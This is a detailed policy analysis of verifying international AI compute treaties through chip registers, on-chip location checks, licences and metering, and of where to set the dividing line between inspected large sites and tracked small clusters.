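**Licences** would make a chip need a regulator's permission to run at full speed. The regulator signs a digital licence for a certain amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it computes, and stops or slows sharply when the allowance runs out. Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number, so the owner cannot copy it to other chips or use it twice. Intel already sells a product, Intel On Demand, that unlocks some functions of its chips with digital licences. Researchers at RAND have proposed a version for AI chips in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its performance.

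A licence for $10^{21}$ FLOP would keep an H100 running for about 23 days at 50% utilisation. The regulator could stop a violation by declining to renew the licence, without sending anyone to the site. A thousand chips with one such licence each could still complete a forbidden run together, so the regulator would have to add up the licences it gave each owner or combine them with limits on linking chips.

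Whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's AI industry. Some researchers have therefore suggested that several governments should have to sign each licence, but they have not worked out what would happen if a government refused or didn't respond.

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates the technical maturity of these functions. It labels a function "near-term" if engineers could build it without new fundamental research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if nobody has a clear path to building it.

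| Function | What exists | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A commercial product on H100s and some later chips | Near-term for commercial use; requires R&D to withstand governments |
| Location check | A prototype on H100s | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Metering | Counters on current chips, without protection against the owner | Requires R&D |
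| Limits on linking | A proposal, with some of the encryption hardware in place | Speculative in the chip; near-term for limits imposed from outside it |
| Licences | A proposal for AI chips; Intel sells a similar feature on other chips | Requires R&D |

Ansari points out that a treaty would most need the functions that are least mature.

### What supporters hope to gain

Inspectors cannot visit every office, but checking a chip's location takes almost the same effort whether it is in an office cupboard or in a hall with ten thousand others. If a registry listed each chip's owner and expected location, a verifier could notice that a thousand chips from 63 addresses had turned up in the same city, which sales records alone would never show.

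Chips that can be checked remotely could also save inspectors' time. Avellar and Grunewald compare ways of checking where exported chips are, and rate both on-site inspections and delay-based location checks as highly effective. They consider the inspections invasive, and the location checks non-invasive but novel. They would run the location checks continuously, follow up odd results with a live video tour, and send inspectors only to high-risk or suspicious sites.

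Requesting a signed reply from a chip can expose fakes that a visitor would miss. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included setting out non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. A replica has no secret key, so it could not have produced a signed reply if an inspector had requested one.

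Supporters also think owners would reveal less this way than they would to a resident inspector. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a trusted module attached to the chip that could measure its distance from a server and report only that it is in a permitted area. The module could also deliberately delay its replies so that the server could not be used to find a more precise location. Military clusters without an internet connection could not take part, and O'Gara and colleagues leave that question open.

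Export control gives governments a reason to start tracking chips before any treaty exists. A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if the US government knew where chips went, it would have less reason to extend its restrictions to countries that smugglers route them through, and chipmakers could keep their customers there. Avellar and Grunewald add that export control would let governments test the tools that an AI agreement would later need. Location checks would still miss chips in crates or warehouses, which are switched off and cannot respond.

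Aarne, Fist and Withers, in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), distinguish owners who hardly try to cheat, owners who spend heavily on cheating but want to avoid discovery, and owners who spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. IAPS puts treaty verification in the last and hardest group, and expects that capable cheats could fool a location check some of the time. Brass and Aarne still think the check is worth having, and compare it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

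The comparison suits export control, where catching half the smugglers is a real gain. It suits MIRI's treaty much less, since Scher and colleagues fear that a single hidden stock of 100,000 chips would break it. Ansari takes a middle position. He thinks the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces the other side can find. Nuclear inspectors apply the same standard to their seals and cameras.

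Chips that enforced the rules themselves could be governed remotely, and Scher and Thiergart note that a verifier may not need to find such chips. But Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the full set of mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the firms began in early 2027, enough chips would be in use sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. O'Gara and colleagues worry about the chips that companies are buying in the meantime, which will be harder to govern.

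Scher and Thiergart describe a faster route for chips already in use: enclosing each one in a tamper-proof case with a small trusted processor that reports its location. They estimate one to two years for development and about a year for production and fitting. Scher and colleagues' objection that somebody has to find the chips first would still apply.

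## The case for sites above a line and tracking below it

A two-tier regime would send inspectors to large clusters and track small ones through the chips' own reports. Suppose the parties drew the line at 1,000 H100-equivalents. A developer with a hall of 100,000 chips would have to open it to inspectors. A university with 200 would keep them on campus, and a verifier would query them over the internet about once a week.

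Nobody seems to have published a complete design for this. Several groups have worked out parts of it, usually for another purpose.

### Who proposes which part

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect a forbidden data centre or training run. A government could use five of them without the other side's permission, such as satellite images and rewards for whistleblowers. Three others are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on chips that report either their location or any forbidden use. Wasil and colleagues expect the methods to make up for one another's weaknesses, but they don't say which methods suit which size of cluster.

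Scher and Thiergart come closer to this scheme. They recommend pursuing both a register of chips, backed by inspections and cameras, and location checks built into the chips. Inspections are possible now but politically hard. Location checks need less access, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure ones were at least two years away. However, they present the two as alternative ways of finding the same chips. They also consider exempting data centres with few AI chips once inspectors have confirmed the count, but they doubt the idea because several sites of 5,000 chips might train a model together. They suggest that governments may have to monitor fairly small sites too.

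The case for a line comes from Baker and colleagues, who limit their scheme to thousands of chips to avoid intruding on smaller users. They propose no tracking for those users, but their verifier must also establish that nobody controls a large scattered collection of chips, which is hard without knowing something about small holdings.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes the upper tier, in which governments would bring every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres and follow new chips from the factory. If developers learned to train dangerous models across clusters below that size, he suggests limiting how much memory such a cluster may have, lowering the size threshold, or asking internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for suspicious traffic. These suggestions do not include continuously tracking small owners' chips.

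Plan A is closer to the plan for inspected sites alone than to the missing two-tier design. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year account of a deal between the United States and China. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, summarises it unofficially in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would trace about 98.5% of existing chips and move them into data centres that each side could audit. The forecasters assume a cheating government would manage to hide the other 1.5%, so those chips don't form a lower tier.

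Some work covers only the inside of a data centre. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 working draft on monitoring what a site computes, a commenter objects that the method fails if a government can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. The author agrees, but treats chip tracking as a mainly political problem outside the draft's scope.

The closest proposal for the lower tier is Avellar and Grunewald's scheme for exported chips, but they were writing about smuggling, and they choose whom to visit by risk, regardless of the site's size.

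### A register of every chip

A two-tier regime would need a common register of chips on both sides of the line. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners report which chips they hold, where they keep them, and each sale they make. They think governments could set this up in under a year.

Inspectors would then check a random sample of the chips at each reported site. If an owner has secretly removed a share $f$ of them, an inspector who looks for $n$ chips will find at least one missing with a probability of about

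$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A verifier who spends an afternoon checking for 300 randomly chosen chips has a 95% chance of detecting that 1% of a site's chips are missing. But 1% of a 100,000-chip site is 1,000 chips, enough to break MIRI's cap in 23 days. To catch smaller thefts, the verifier would need larger samples or permanent cameras.

New chips are fairly easy to register because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, by Scher and Thiergart's count. Old chips are harder to register because millions were already in use in 2024 and, as far as Scher and Thiergart knew, nobody kept a central record. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing owners' reports with customs records and large payments to chipmakers. The comparison would show, for example, if a region had imported far more chips than its data centres had declared.

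### Sorting the chips

The register would have to group chips into clusters before anyone could assign them to a tier. If it grouped them by building, a company could run 100 clusters of 900 chips each, 90,000 in all, without inspection. Baker and colleagues' definition of a cluster would prevent this because it counts chips in different places together if one entity controls them. But it would also require inspections of a state university system with 60 chips on each of 20 campuses. A treaty could set a higher line for an owner's total than for any one cluster, but negotiators would then have to agree on two numbers.

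Verification above the line would mostly follow the plan for inspected sites. Wasil and colleagues distinguish periodic visits, inspectors who are always present, and challenge inspections, and a two-tier regime could match these to the size of the site. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register, look for signs of tampering and read the chips' activity logs. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need such logs to detect a forbidden training run, so even the upper tier would depend somewhat on the hardware.

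Below the line, each chip would answer a signed challenge at regular intervals, as in the location checks already described. The right interval depends on how much damage missing chips could do before someone went to look for them:

$$\text{time between check-ins} + \text{time to arrange a visit} < \frac{\text{compute cap}}{\text{missing chips} \times \text{FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

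With a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, 1,000 missing H100s would need about 23 days to reach it, so weekly check-ins would leave two weeks for an inspector to arrive. Ten thousand would need little more than two days, so even daily check-ins would leave only a day or so.

Chips that are never moved are a bigger problem, because a location check doesn't show what they are computing. A university with 999 H100s could answer every check-in from its own campus and still break the same cap in 23 days. Under a cap this strict, the chips would also need tamper-resistant meters, which nobody has built yet. Under a looser rule, knowing where the chips were might be enough at first. If the agreement aimed only to catch runs as large as 5,000 H100s working for three months, the university would need 15 months to do that much computing.

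### When to send someone

Inspectors should visit when chips stop responding, or when many chips are detected in an area where the register lists only a few.

Most chips that miss a check-in will have an innocent explanation. If a country has 100,000 dispersed chips and one in a thousand misses its weekly check-in because of a fault or a power cut, that makes 100 missed check-ins a week, or about 5,000 a year. Scher and colleagues would allow 20 challenge inspections a year. A verifier would therefore have to reserve inspections for groups of chips, such as 50 from the same supplier that miss check-ins in the same week. For anything smaller, a phone call or a live video tour could come first. Owners who planned to switch chips off could give notice.

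The crowding alarm would work best when chips have been moved long distances. If a buyer moved 1,000 chips from all over Europe to one industrial estate near Warsaw, their replies to location checks would show it. The replies would hardly change if the chips came from around Warsaw, because the checks are accurate only to about 100 km.

Somebody also has to decide that a visit is justified. National officials could handle routine cases while foreign inspectors watch, as Scher and colleagues propose for their search for small sites. That would help little if the government itself had collected the chips. Foreign inspectors would then need a challenge inspection, which the accused country could veto under MIRI's draft. The critical essay *AI 2040* finds a similar gap in Plan A, which details how to make computing visible to governments but lacks procedures for making decisions. A regime that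 tracked small owners would need those procedures more than one that inspected only large sites, because it would produce many more ambiguous alarms.

### Chips that cross the line

The regime needs a rule for clusters that grow and for clusters that shrink. Growth is simpler. A university with 900 H100s that wanted 200 more would apply before the order shipped, and the seller would deliver only after inspectors had prepared the building. The register would help, since buyer and seller would both have to report the sale.

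Shrinking is harder to handle. If the line were 1,000 chips, a company with 1,200 could escape inspection by selling 300 to a friendly firm nearby. A two-tier regime could copy the transfer rules in MIRI's draft and keep inspecting both firms for, say, a year after the sale. Any line will still give owners a reason to stay just below it.

Limits on linking chips could make it harder to cross the line in secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, which could still run models for users and train small ones but could not efficiently join a larger training run. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tested the idea on AI chips and found that bandwidth limits do separate training from inference. Another team, Amodo, has built a prototype that applies such limits to single server trays.

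If every owner below the line had to accept limits on the links between their chips, a cheat who gathered chips from ten owners could not simply connect them. However, inspectors would have to visit each owner once to install the limits, and training methods that need little communication between chips could make the limits less effective.

### Why split the chips at all

The main advantage of inspecting only large sites is that inspectors would go where the computing power is. Visiting one site with 100,000 H100s covers as many chips as visiting 500 universities with 200 each. The draft agreement for inspected sites covers clusters as small as 17 chips, so its inspectors would spend much of their effort on places that hold a small part of the total. Consolidating chips into fewer sites reduces the number of places to visit, but only after all those chips have been moved.

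The split would also reduce the number of chips whose verification depends on their own security. If a country had a million H100-equivalents, 95% of them in large sites, and its engineers learned to forge the chips' replies, a regime of on-chip controls alone could lose track of all of them. A two-tier regime would lose track of the 50,000 outside those sites, and inspectors could still count the rest by hand.

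Whether losing 50,000 chips is tolerable depends on the purpose of the agreement. If networked together, they would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 11 hours. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that a government training in secret on its hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason they want the deal to achieve its aims within ten or twenty years. On that view, a two-tier regime could tolerate some cheating in the lower tier. The dispersed chips would, however, add to those that nobody found. In the imaginary country, the two together would make up about 6.5% of the total, over four times the share behind the forecasters' estimate.

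Small owners would keep their hardware, which could matter a lot for getting an agreement through a parliament. Researchers who can now open a server, swap a part or test a new network card would lose that ability under the plan for inspected sites. A two-tier regime could still encourage them to move their chips to large data centres, which would also spare them the check-ins. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and start-ups that move, and cheap public computing so that they need fewer chips of their own.

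Governments could also begin inspecting large sites while engineers were still working on secure location checks. Until those checks were ready, though, governments would have only a register and sales records for tracking chips below the line. MIRI's plan has the same weakness for its small holdings, but with a line at 1,000, a single address below it could hold more than 60 times as many chips as under MIRI's plan.

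### What each owner would give up

The three regimes affect different owners very differently. In the table, inspected sites follow MIRI's draft, on-chip controls mean location checks plus metering or licences on every chip, and the two-tier regime has a line at 1,000 H100-equivalents with location checks below it.

| Owner | Inspected sites for nearly all chips | On-chip controls alone | Two-tier regime |
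|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with 100,000 chips | Chips stay if inspectors can secure the building. Inspectors, cameras and checks on declared work. | No resident inspectors. Every chip reports its location and workload or needs a licence. | Same as under inspected sites. |
| University with 200 chips | Chips move to a declared site, where inspectors check their use. Staff work remotely. | Chips stay. Every chip reports its location and workload or needs a licence. | Chips stay. The university registers them and answers check-ins. Visits only after an alarm. |
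| Individual with 4 chips | Chips stay, with no routine monitoring. Governments may record the sale. | Chips stay. Every chip reports its location and workload or needs a licence. | Chips stay. The owner registers them and answers check-ins. Visits only after an alarm. |

The university gains most from the two-tier regime because it avoids the move and nobody looks at its research unless something goes wrong. But if a strict cap made location checks insufficient and forced the regime to add metering, the university would be no better off than under on-chip controls alone.

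The developer gains almost nothing from the two-tier regime compared with inspected sites, and would probably prefer on-chip controls, which let it keep inspectors out of its buildings. The individual would be better off under the MIRI plan, which otherwise looks like the harshest of the three, because it would leave four chips in a spare room alone, while the two-tier regime would register them and check their location every week.

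### Surveillance of small owners

The most serious objection to the lower tier is that an agreement meant to restrain a few large developers would bring the state, and perhaps a foreign state, into contact with people who could not train a dangerous model if they tried. Four H100s would need about 16 years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that hardware-based methods raise concerns about privacy, national sovereignty and misuse. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. One safeguard they propose is to verify only large-scale computing, and tracking small owners would remove that safeguard.

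Critics said much the same of Plan A, and some called it an Orwellian dystopia. Alexander answers them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the plan to American rules on drugs such as Xanax: factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that any doctor in the state can read. His rough guess is that chips would cost a few per cent more, and that the chip industry would go from about average regulation to being among the most heavily regulated in the country. He adds that the Trump administration already tightened its chip rules in January 2026. Chipmakers must now verify their customers' identities and make sure those customers verify the identities of their own customers.

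The comparison works well for regulating factories, data centres and sales, but less well for the lower tier, since a patient who has bought Xanax doesn't have to report each week that they still have the pills. Alexander also concedes that the drug rules are a great nuisance to doctors and patients, and that patients sometimes miss prescriptions because of paperwork problems. A student whose firewall blocked the check-ins might have similar trouble, especially if missed replies made a chip switch itself off. Under Plan A, either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips' work. Tracking doesn't require such a switch, but if a treaty included one, Baker and colleagues would want several parties to approve its use.

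Defenders of the lower tier have better answers. Few individuals own H100s, since four cost about $125,000 at 2025 prices. A location check shows roughly which region a machine is in and nothing about its user or the work it does, so it reveals less than most phones do. The parties could also exempt the smallest holdings from check-ins but still record the sale of those chips.

Exempting holdings of up to four chips from check-ins would let somebody gather 1,000 chips unseen through 250 buyers, compared with 63 under MIRI's limit of 16. Organising 250 false buyers is harder, and more people could reveal the scheme, but a government could manage it. Scher and Thiergart expect the risk from dangerous AI to outweigh the drawbacks of monitoring in most cases, which suggests that they would accept some intrusion to close this gap. People who doubt that risk will see little reason to accept the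 intrusion.

The definition of an AI chip, not the dividing line, would protect owners of ordinary computers, since the regime tracks AI chips on both sides of the line. Scher and Thiergart take their definition from US export controls, which consider a chip's performance and whether its maker sells it for data centres. The US government has already rewritten those criteria once. Scher and Thiergart warn that if developers learned to pool gaming cards for training, reducing the resulting risk could create major privacy problems.

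The AI Futures Project proposes a way to handle consumer devices without tracking anyone. It estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, more than a government could use in secret. If production of consumer devices were heading for about twice today's level, the project would cap it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

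## Where the dividing line should sit

Scher and colleagues would bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site, while Baker and colleagues would look only at activity involving thousands of chips. They disagree partly about how much intrusion owners should accept, but most of the gap exists because the two groups want to catch training runs of very different sizes.

### Deriving the line from the cap

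The formula for training time also works in reverse. Negotiators who have agreed a compute cap, and decided how long a cluster outside declared sites should need to break it, can solve for the number of chips:

$$\text{dividing line} = \frac{\text{compute cap}}{\text{delay wanted} \times \text{FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, each chip delivers about $10^{15}$. Two years is about $6.3 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, so their cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP gives

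$$\frac{10^{24}}{6.3 \times 10^{7} \times 10^{15}} \approx 16 \text{ chips}$$

The same 16 chips would need only 7.3 days for a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP, the size at which the draft starts to require approval. Scher and colleagues accept that people could evade the approval rule with undeclared chips, but a prohibited run on those chips would be impractically slow.

A looser agreement could cap training runs at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the compute used by the largest runs according to estimates from late 2025. With the same two-year delay, the dividing line would then be near 8,000 chips.

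| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 990 years |
| 100 | 116 days | 158 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days |

Other proposals set caps between these or above them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds from several plans for international agreements. One plan, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, caps training at $10^{25}$ FLOP, which puts the line at about 160 chips for a two-year delay. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* forbid only runs above $10^{27}$ FLOP, which would raise the line to about 16,000 chips.

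Miotti and Aguirre would also regulate smaller runs and clusters, requiring licences for runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP and for hardware above a certain speed. Measured in H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic, the hardware threshold would be about 50 chips for Miotti and colleagues and about 500 for Aguirre. A treaty can therefore ban runs above one size and also supervise clusters far too small to attempt them.

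### How much delay is enough

The delay should be long enough for somebody to notice a forbidden run and stop it before it finishes. The arithmetic does not require that delay to be two years. An inspector who learned of the run after it finished could punish the owner but could not undo the training, because a developer can copy a finished model, and Barnett points out that nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

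Under MIRI's plan, any warning about a cluster of 16 chips or fewer would have to come from informers or sales records, and it seems reasonable to allow two years for that.

A tracking tier could work with less if the chips reported how much they had computed. Suppose meters reported once a week and a government needed four more weeks to investigate and switch the machines off. With this five-week delay, a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would allow a dividing line of about 330 chips. This depends on tamper-resistant meters, which nobody has built yet.

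A dividing line of 1,000 chips fits MIRI's cap badly, even with good meters. A cluster that size needs only 12 days to reach the cap, so weekly readings could leave governments as few as five days to notice something odd, agree on a visit and reach the building. That line suits a cap closer to today's largest runs, which the same cluster would need 16 years to reach.

Two years also overstates the delay for one kind of violation. The draft bans post-training (further training) that uses more than $10^{23}$ FLOP on any model that existed before the agreement. Sixteen chips could reach that limit in about 72 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. A violator with 16 chips would probably do better to modify one of these than to spend two years training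 a new model. Negotiators would have to lower the line to one or two chips to get a two-year delay for this rule as well.

These lines also don't stop people from running a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights (learned numbers) of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so 16 H100s, with 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, can hold them. If such a model were dangerous to run, governments would have to monitor even very small clusters, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult. A line based on training time is therefore useful only if the agreement starts before anyone has trained such a model.

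### Finding clusters of a given size

Scher and colleagues say data centres with 100,000 chips are easy for governments to find, and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They expect even the 16-chip line to be challenging, and chose it partly because a lower one would be harder still.

Cooling equipment is the main clue to a large cluster, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat takes tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks unusual in a satellite image.

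Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets can cool a thousand chips. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings also have. Drones and aircraft would take sharper pictures, but the equipment would still look ordinary.

There is little evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts. It comes from a program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

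The limit also depends on power, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that OpenAI tripled its data centre power in 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold. If computing power per megawatt kept growing by about a third a year for two years, 10 megawatts of new hardware would provide about 18,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Satellites that could detect the same buildings as before would then miss clusters with more computing power.

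Electricity records would help identify large sites because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, and US officials have identified 137 such mines. A hundred-chip cluster would be harder to pick out because it draws about 100 kilowatts, roughly as much as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those.

All this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. So a line at 10,000 would match what governments can find when owners are careless or slow to report, but not what they can find when another government is cheating.

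### How much of the total each line would capture

A high dividing line is attractive if most chips are in large clusters. MIRI's team and Barnett both say that a large majority are. Public data also suggest this, but they have large gaps.

The clearest figures are on ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million advanced AI chips and identify an owner for 15.7 million (78%) of them. If a treaty added up all the chips that each company controlled, even a line at 100,000 chips would cover about 70% of the world's capacity.

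Sorting chips by building gives a much less certain answer. Epoch AI has confirmed the location of only about 15% of the chips, partly because it looks for sites that are large and visible in public sources. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips, not where they are. If the big cloud companies keep nearly all their chips in sites of more than 10,000 chips, a line at 10,000 would capture roughly three-quarters of all chips. That seems plausible, but nobody can confirm it from published data.

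*GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 500 clusters by size. The database covered only an estimated 10–20% of global cluster performance in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative, though it may exaggerate the share of compute in large clusters because companies announce their largest clusters and rarely mention small installations.

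Lines at 1,000, 100 and 16 would each add part of the remaining quarter, which is about 4.5 million chips, but the public data don't show how much each would add. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of these chips to China as a whole, not counting smuggled chips, and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

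Scher and colleagues' warning about the absolute number of unmonitored chips applies here too. One per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000. If these were H100s working together, they would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in under an hour and a half and $5 \times 10^{26}$ in about a month. A line that captured 99% of the world's chips could therefore be adequate under the looser cap, if the remaining 1% belonged to many unconnected owners, but still fail badly under MIRI's.

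### Whom each line would affect

Announced clusters give some idea of who would fall on each side of the line. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists the original Colossus, now run by SpaceXAI, at 200,000 chips and two Meta clusters at 24,576 each. Among public research machines, Germany's JUPITER has 23,536 chips and Switzerland's Alps has 10,752. A line at 10,000 chips would therefore require inspections at a Swiss national computing centre but not at ChronoScale, a commercial cluster with 6,144 chips.

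Delta in Illinois, Jean Zay in France and ASPIRE 2A in Singapore are smaller, with 352 to 440 of Nvidia's older A100 chips each. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so each machine amounts to roughly 110 to 140 H100-equivalents. They would be in the upper tier if the line were at 16 or 100 H100-equivalents, but in the lower tier if it were at 1,000. They are among the least likely places for a secret project because they are shared research facilities that publish their chip counts.

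The number of sites to inspect rises quickly as the dividing line falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is comparable to the 700 or so nuclear facilities the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts, about the size of a hundred-chip cluster, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Visiting 30,000 sites once a year would mean 120 visits every working day.

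Many of those data centres contain no AI chips, so the real number would be lower. The number of chips also limits the number of sites. If only the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner were in small sites, they could fill at most 4,500 sites of 1,000 chips, or 45,000 sites of 100.

| Line (H100-equivalents) | Could outsiders find a cluster of this size? | Data centres this size or larger, for any purpose | Price of the chips at the line (2025) |
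|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Hardly ever | No good estimate | $0.5 million |
| 100 | Rarely | 10,000 to 30,000 | $3 million |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | $31 million |
| 10,000 | Mostly, unless the owner hides it | 335 to 1,325 | $310 million |
| 100,000 | Yes, though concealment is possible | No good estimate | $3.1 billion |

The price of 16 H100s keeps ordinary people from crossing the line by accident. Scher and colleagues point out that a few old games consoles don't add up to that much compute. They set their limit on connections between servers at 25 gigabits per second partly because home internet is slower than that. Sixteen H100-equivalents can be fewer than 16 chips, though. Epoch AI counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so seven of them would be right at the limit.

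A higher line would exempt more owners from inspection, but it would also let someone who wanted to hide acquire more computing power. Many companies can afford $31 million, and it is a trivial expense for a government.

### Is 16 far too low?

Critics of MIRI's number can argue that it is too low. Sixteen H100s would need 990 years to match one of the largest runs of 2025 (first table, right-hand column), far longer than any ban is likely to last. Those runs have not caused a catastrophe, so a treaty could presumably tolerate clusters that would need decades to match one.

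One version of this argument allows 50 years to match a frontier run and assumes that better algorithms will cut the work by a factor of ten. This gives a line of about 64 chips with 16-bit arithmetic, or 32 with the 8-bit arithmetic that MIRI assumes. But tenfold is a very low figure for 50 years of progress, since by most estimates algorithms have recently improved that much in about two years or less. With a hundredfold improvement and 8-bit arithmetic, the line falls to three chips.

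So with less generous assumptions, the critic's method gives a number close to MIRI's or below it. The two sides disagree mainly about the cap. The critic wants to keep small clusters from matching the largest existing models, while the draft forbids runs 500 times smaller. Anyone who accepts a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP and wants a two-year delay has to accept a threshold near 16 chips.

Scher and colleagues defend the low cap by arguing that a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. They wanted the cap to be below the level at which they expect danger, with room for algorithms to improve before the agreement starts. Existing models show that runs of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP were survivable with 2025 algorithms, but they are weaker evidence about what the same amount of computing could do with later algorithms.

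The critics have a better point about memory. Chips must hold the model they are training along with a good deal of temporary data, and the 1.28 terabytes on 16 H100s is too little for the largest models, however long the cluster runs. This suggests that a line at 16 chips errs on the safe side for training new models. The memory limit does little to prevent the 72-day route through post-training, though, since an owner could choose a model that fits.

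A lower threshold is more cautious, but each step down from 100 chips to 16 brings in more university departments and start-ups. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the threshold falls, because more people could break the rules.

### Clusters of 100 to 10,000 chips

Clusters with between about 100 and 10,000 chips are the hardest to place on either side of the line. Outsiders can't reliably find them, and under MIRI's cap the smallest could complete a forbidden run in four months and the largest in little more than a day.

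Satellites would be of little use for finding small clusters, so governments would have to rely on sales records and owners' reports. Koopmanschap and Barten are somewhat optimistic because a small cluster is no harder to monitor than a large one once inspectors know about it. They also note that if governments tracked all new chips from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

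The upper tier would need the same register as the lower one if the dividing line were low. Suppose good meters allowed a line at 330 chips. Inspectors would have to enter every cluster above that size, but from the outside they could expect to spot only those of about 10,000 chips or more. They would rely on the register to find the rest, so gaps in it would leave gaps in both tiers.

Under a strict cap, registration, location checks and occasional visits would not be enough. A cluster of 100 H100s could complete three runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP between annual visits. Inspectors with access to tamper-proof logs would learn about the runs only afterwards, when the owner could already have copied the models. For clusters of this size, the lower tier would need frequent reports on how much the chips had computed, and officials ready to act on them within weeks. Even that would probably be too slow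 for clusters of more than a few hundred chips, which would belong in declared sites.

With the looser cap of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a single cluster in this range is much less worrying. Ten thousand chips would need 19 months to reach the cap, so a register, location checks and a yearly visit might be enough. The danger would come from several owners acting together. Ten clusters of 9,000 chips each could reach the cap in about 64 days if low-communication training let them work together without much loss. Each cluster would still pass its location checks. The tracking tier would need a way to discover that ten apparently separate owners were training the same model, which would mean examining contracts, money and network traffic as well as chips.

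Scher and Thiergart consider exempting data centres with few chips from monitoring. They would also look at the type of chip, which could exempt owners of older or unsuitable hardware.

Barnett suggests that governments act before any treaty exists, by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging those buyers to rent computing from cloud companies. A start-up that rents 500 chips from Amazon does not add a site, and the chips stay in a building that is easy to find. The policy would be most useful if it began soon, because the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly and a later government could not easily reverse that. It would also weaken the main attraction of a two-tier regime, which is that small owners keep their own machines. If most universities and start-ups had already switched to renting, the lower tier would have few small owners to protect.

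## Whether a fixed line can last as training methods change

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for writing a number into an agreement. But the explosive energy of a kiloton doesn't change, while a developer can train a better model each year with the same number of FLOP. If negotiators base the line on today's training methods, clusters below it will become more dangerous over time unless somebody lowers the line or slows research on training methods.

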